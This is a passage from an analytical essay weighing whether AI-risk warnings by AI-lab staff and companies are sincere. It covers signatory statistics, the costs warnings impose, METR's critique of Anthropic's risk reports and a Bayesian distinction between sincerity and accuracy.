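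Most of the signatories risked little by signing. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so staff at those companies were agreeing with powerful colleagues. OpenAI also endorsed the statement as a company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI's view that the world may "at some point in the future" need to pace AI's progress. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, only the option of one. A rule that slowed every company equally would also harm each of them less than slowing down alone.

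Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or 24%, stayed anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but others presumably thought that a public signature could hurt them. An anonymous signature doesn't build the signer's reputation, so vanity is a poor explanation for it. But it also carries less risk, so it is weaker evidence of strong conviction.

Seventy signatories left comments, and their views differed widely. A manager at Anthropic called building systems smarter than humans without international rules "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Another Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. A data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely, and a researcher at Google feared that a badly planned attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good. The signatures therefore don't show that the signatories agreed on how large the risk is.

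Some current staff have given stronger warnings under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Newport's *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay* quotes this and a similar statement by Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, who thinks extinction could come in the next few years. Most managers would dislike such statements shortly before a share offering, but an employee can make them more safely at a company whose chief executive also talks about disaster than at one that denies the danger.

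Such people may stay because they don't fully believe their own numbers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, and we might expect someone who really believed there was a one-in-ten chance of extinction to listen. But one person's departure barely slows a large company, and a safety researcher may reasonably think that the danger would be greater without them, though a large salary also gives them a strong motive to believe this.

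We learn much less from an employee staying than from one leaving. Suppose that in a given year 5% of employees who are convinced of the risk resign, and 1% of those who are unconvinced do. A resignation multiplies the odds that the person was convinced by five. Staying multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes them. Critics who point to everyone who stays are right that most people who give warnings have given up little to do so, but staying doesn't prove that their warnings are insincere.

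### What warnings cost and earn companies

How much a company suffers for issuing a warning depends on who acts on it. Axios reports that in April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The announcement advertised the model's power, but it also prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Nolan reports that Anthropic later had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

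A company that wanted only publicity would have preferred not to lose weeks of sales, but Anthropic may not have expected this reaction when it made the announcement. An unexpected cost is weak evidence of sincerity, because it can't have deterred anybody. Later warnings should be more informative, since companies now know they may lose sales.

The same applies to lawsuits. In November 2026, plaintiffs suing AI companies cited the leaders' own warnings. Executives who exaggerated the danger for effect now have a strong reason to stop, while those who believe the danger is real have a reason to keep warning about it, perhaps in more careful language. Coxon had already complained in September that executives and senior researchers softened their public statements. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him saying that the same people "express fear privately".

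Politicians have also used the warnings to ask for more than the companies offered. In August Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, cited the staff statement when he called for mandatory rules (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *STATEMENT*, 2026). A month later the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter from the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, who wanted the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, without waiting for the federal government. Signing the statement required no sacrifice in July but could lead to a large one if legislators hold the companies to it.

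Such proposals could also help the companies that warned, if the resulting rules burden their rivals more. A company risks little by making a broad call for regulation while nobody knows what the law will contain. Support for a specific bill that would delay the company's own next model would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the company kept supporting the bill once it looked likely to pass.

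Share prices could eventually show whether investors see warnings as good or bad news. Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public when Coxon resigned, so there was no market price to watch. Researchers could compare a listed company's share price with those of similar companies just after a warning. If the company's shares fell by 3% while the others fell by 1%, the warning may have cost it about 2% of its value, or $40 billion for a company worth $2 trillion. Researchers would need many such cases, because companies often announce dangers and new abilities together, and investors may be reacting to the abilities.

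### What Anthropic wrote about its own models

METR's criticism of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report suggests that the company understated how fast AI is improving itself, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it exaggerated danger whenever it could. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a doubling and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher.

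METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that calling the result about two would have been more informative than calling it below two. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

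This fits an interest in dismissing risk better than an interest in exaggerating it. The same company may also have both interests, and they may affect different statements. Warning that future AI could be catastrophic attracts attention and commits the company to little. Admitting that its present models may have crossed a warning threshold, as METR thought plausible, invites demands that it act. An executive could sincerely fear future AI while the company describes its current products as favourably as the evidence allows.

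The difference in wording may also be innocent. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR later made its own estimate of how much faster the models were improving, and its staff would not have been surprised by any value from about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also let METR read the private version, which is how the difference in wording became known.

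rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that elsewhere in the report, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. A company determined to reassure readers would have had little reason to publish that. One favourable rounding is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate policy, but it shows why outsiders should check reassuring statements as carefully as alarming ones.

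### Why sincerity is not accuracy

The managers who bought second homes during the American housing boom bet their own money on their beliefs, and they were wrong. A resignation can likewise show that someone is frightened without showing that the danger is real.

The testimony example can be extended to separate the two. Suppose a researcher would become convinced of the danger 60% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. The researcher's conviction is then worth a doubling of the odds that the danger is real. As before, the researcher gives a warning 80% of the time when convinced, and either 40% or 10% of the time when not. A listener who starts by giving the danger a 10% chance should respond like this:

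| What the listener learns | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|
| A warning that unconvinced people give 40% of the time | 12% |
| A warning that unconvinced people give 10% of the time | 16% |
| Proof that the researcher is completely sincere | 18% |

In this example, even perfect proof of sincerity can't raise the listener's estimate above 18%, because sincere researchers are often wrong. To go higher, the listener needs evidence that people become convinced mainly when the danger is real. Coxon would not have provided that evidence even by giving up ten times as much money.

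If one researcher's conviction doubles the odds that a claim is true, ten researchers who reached that conviction independently would multiply the odds by 1,024. But if all ten based their view on the same test results, they would only double the odds.
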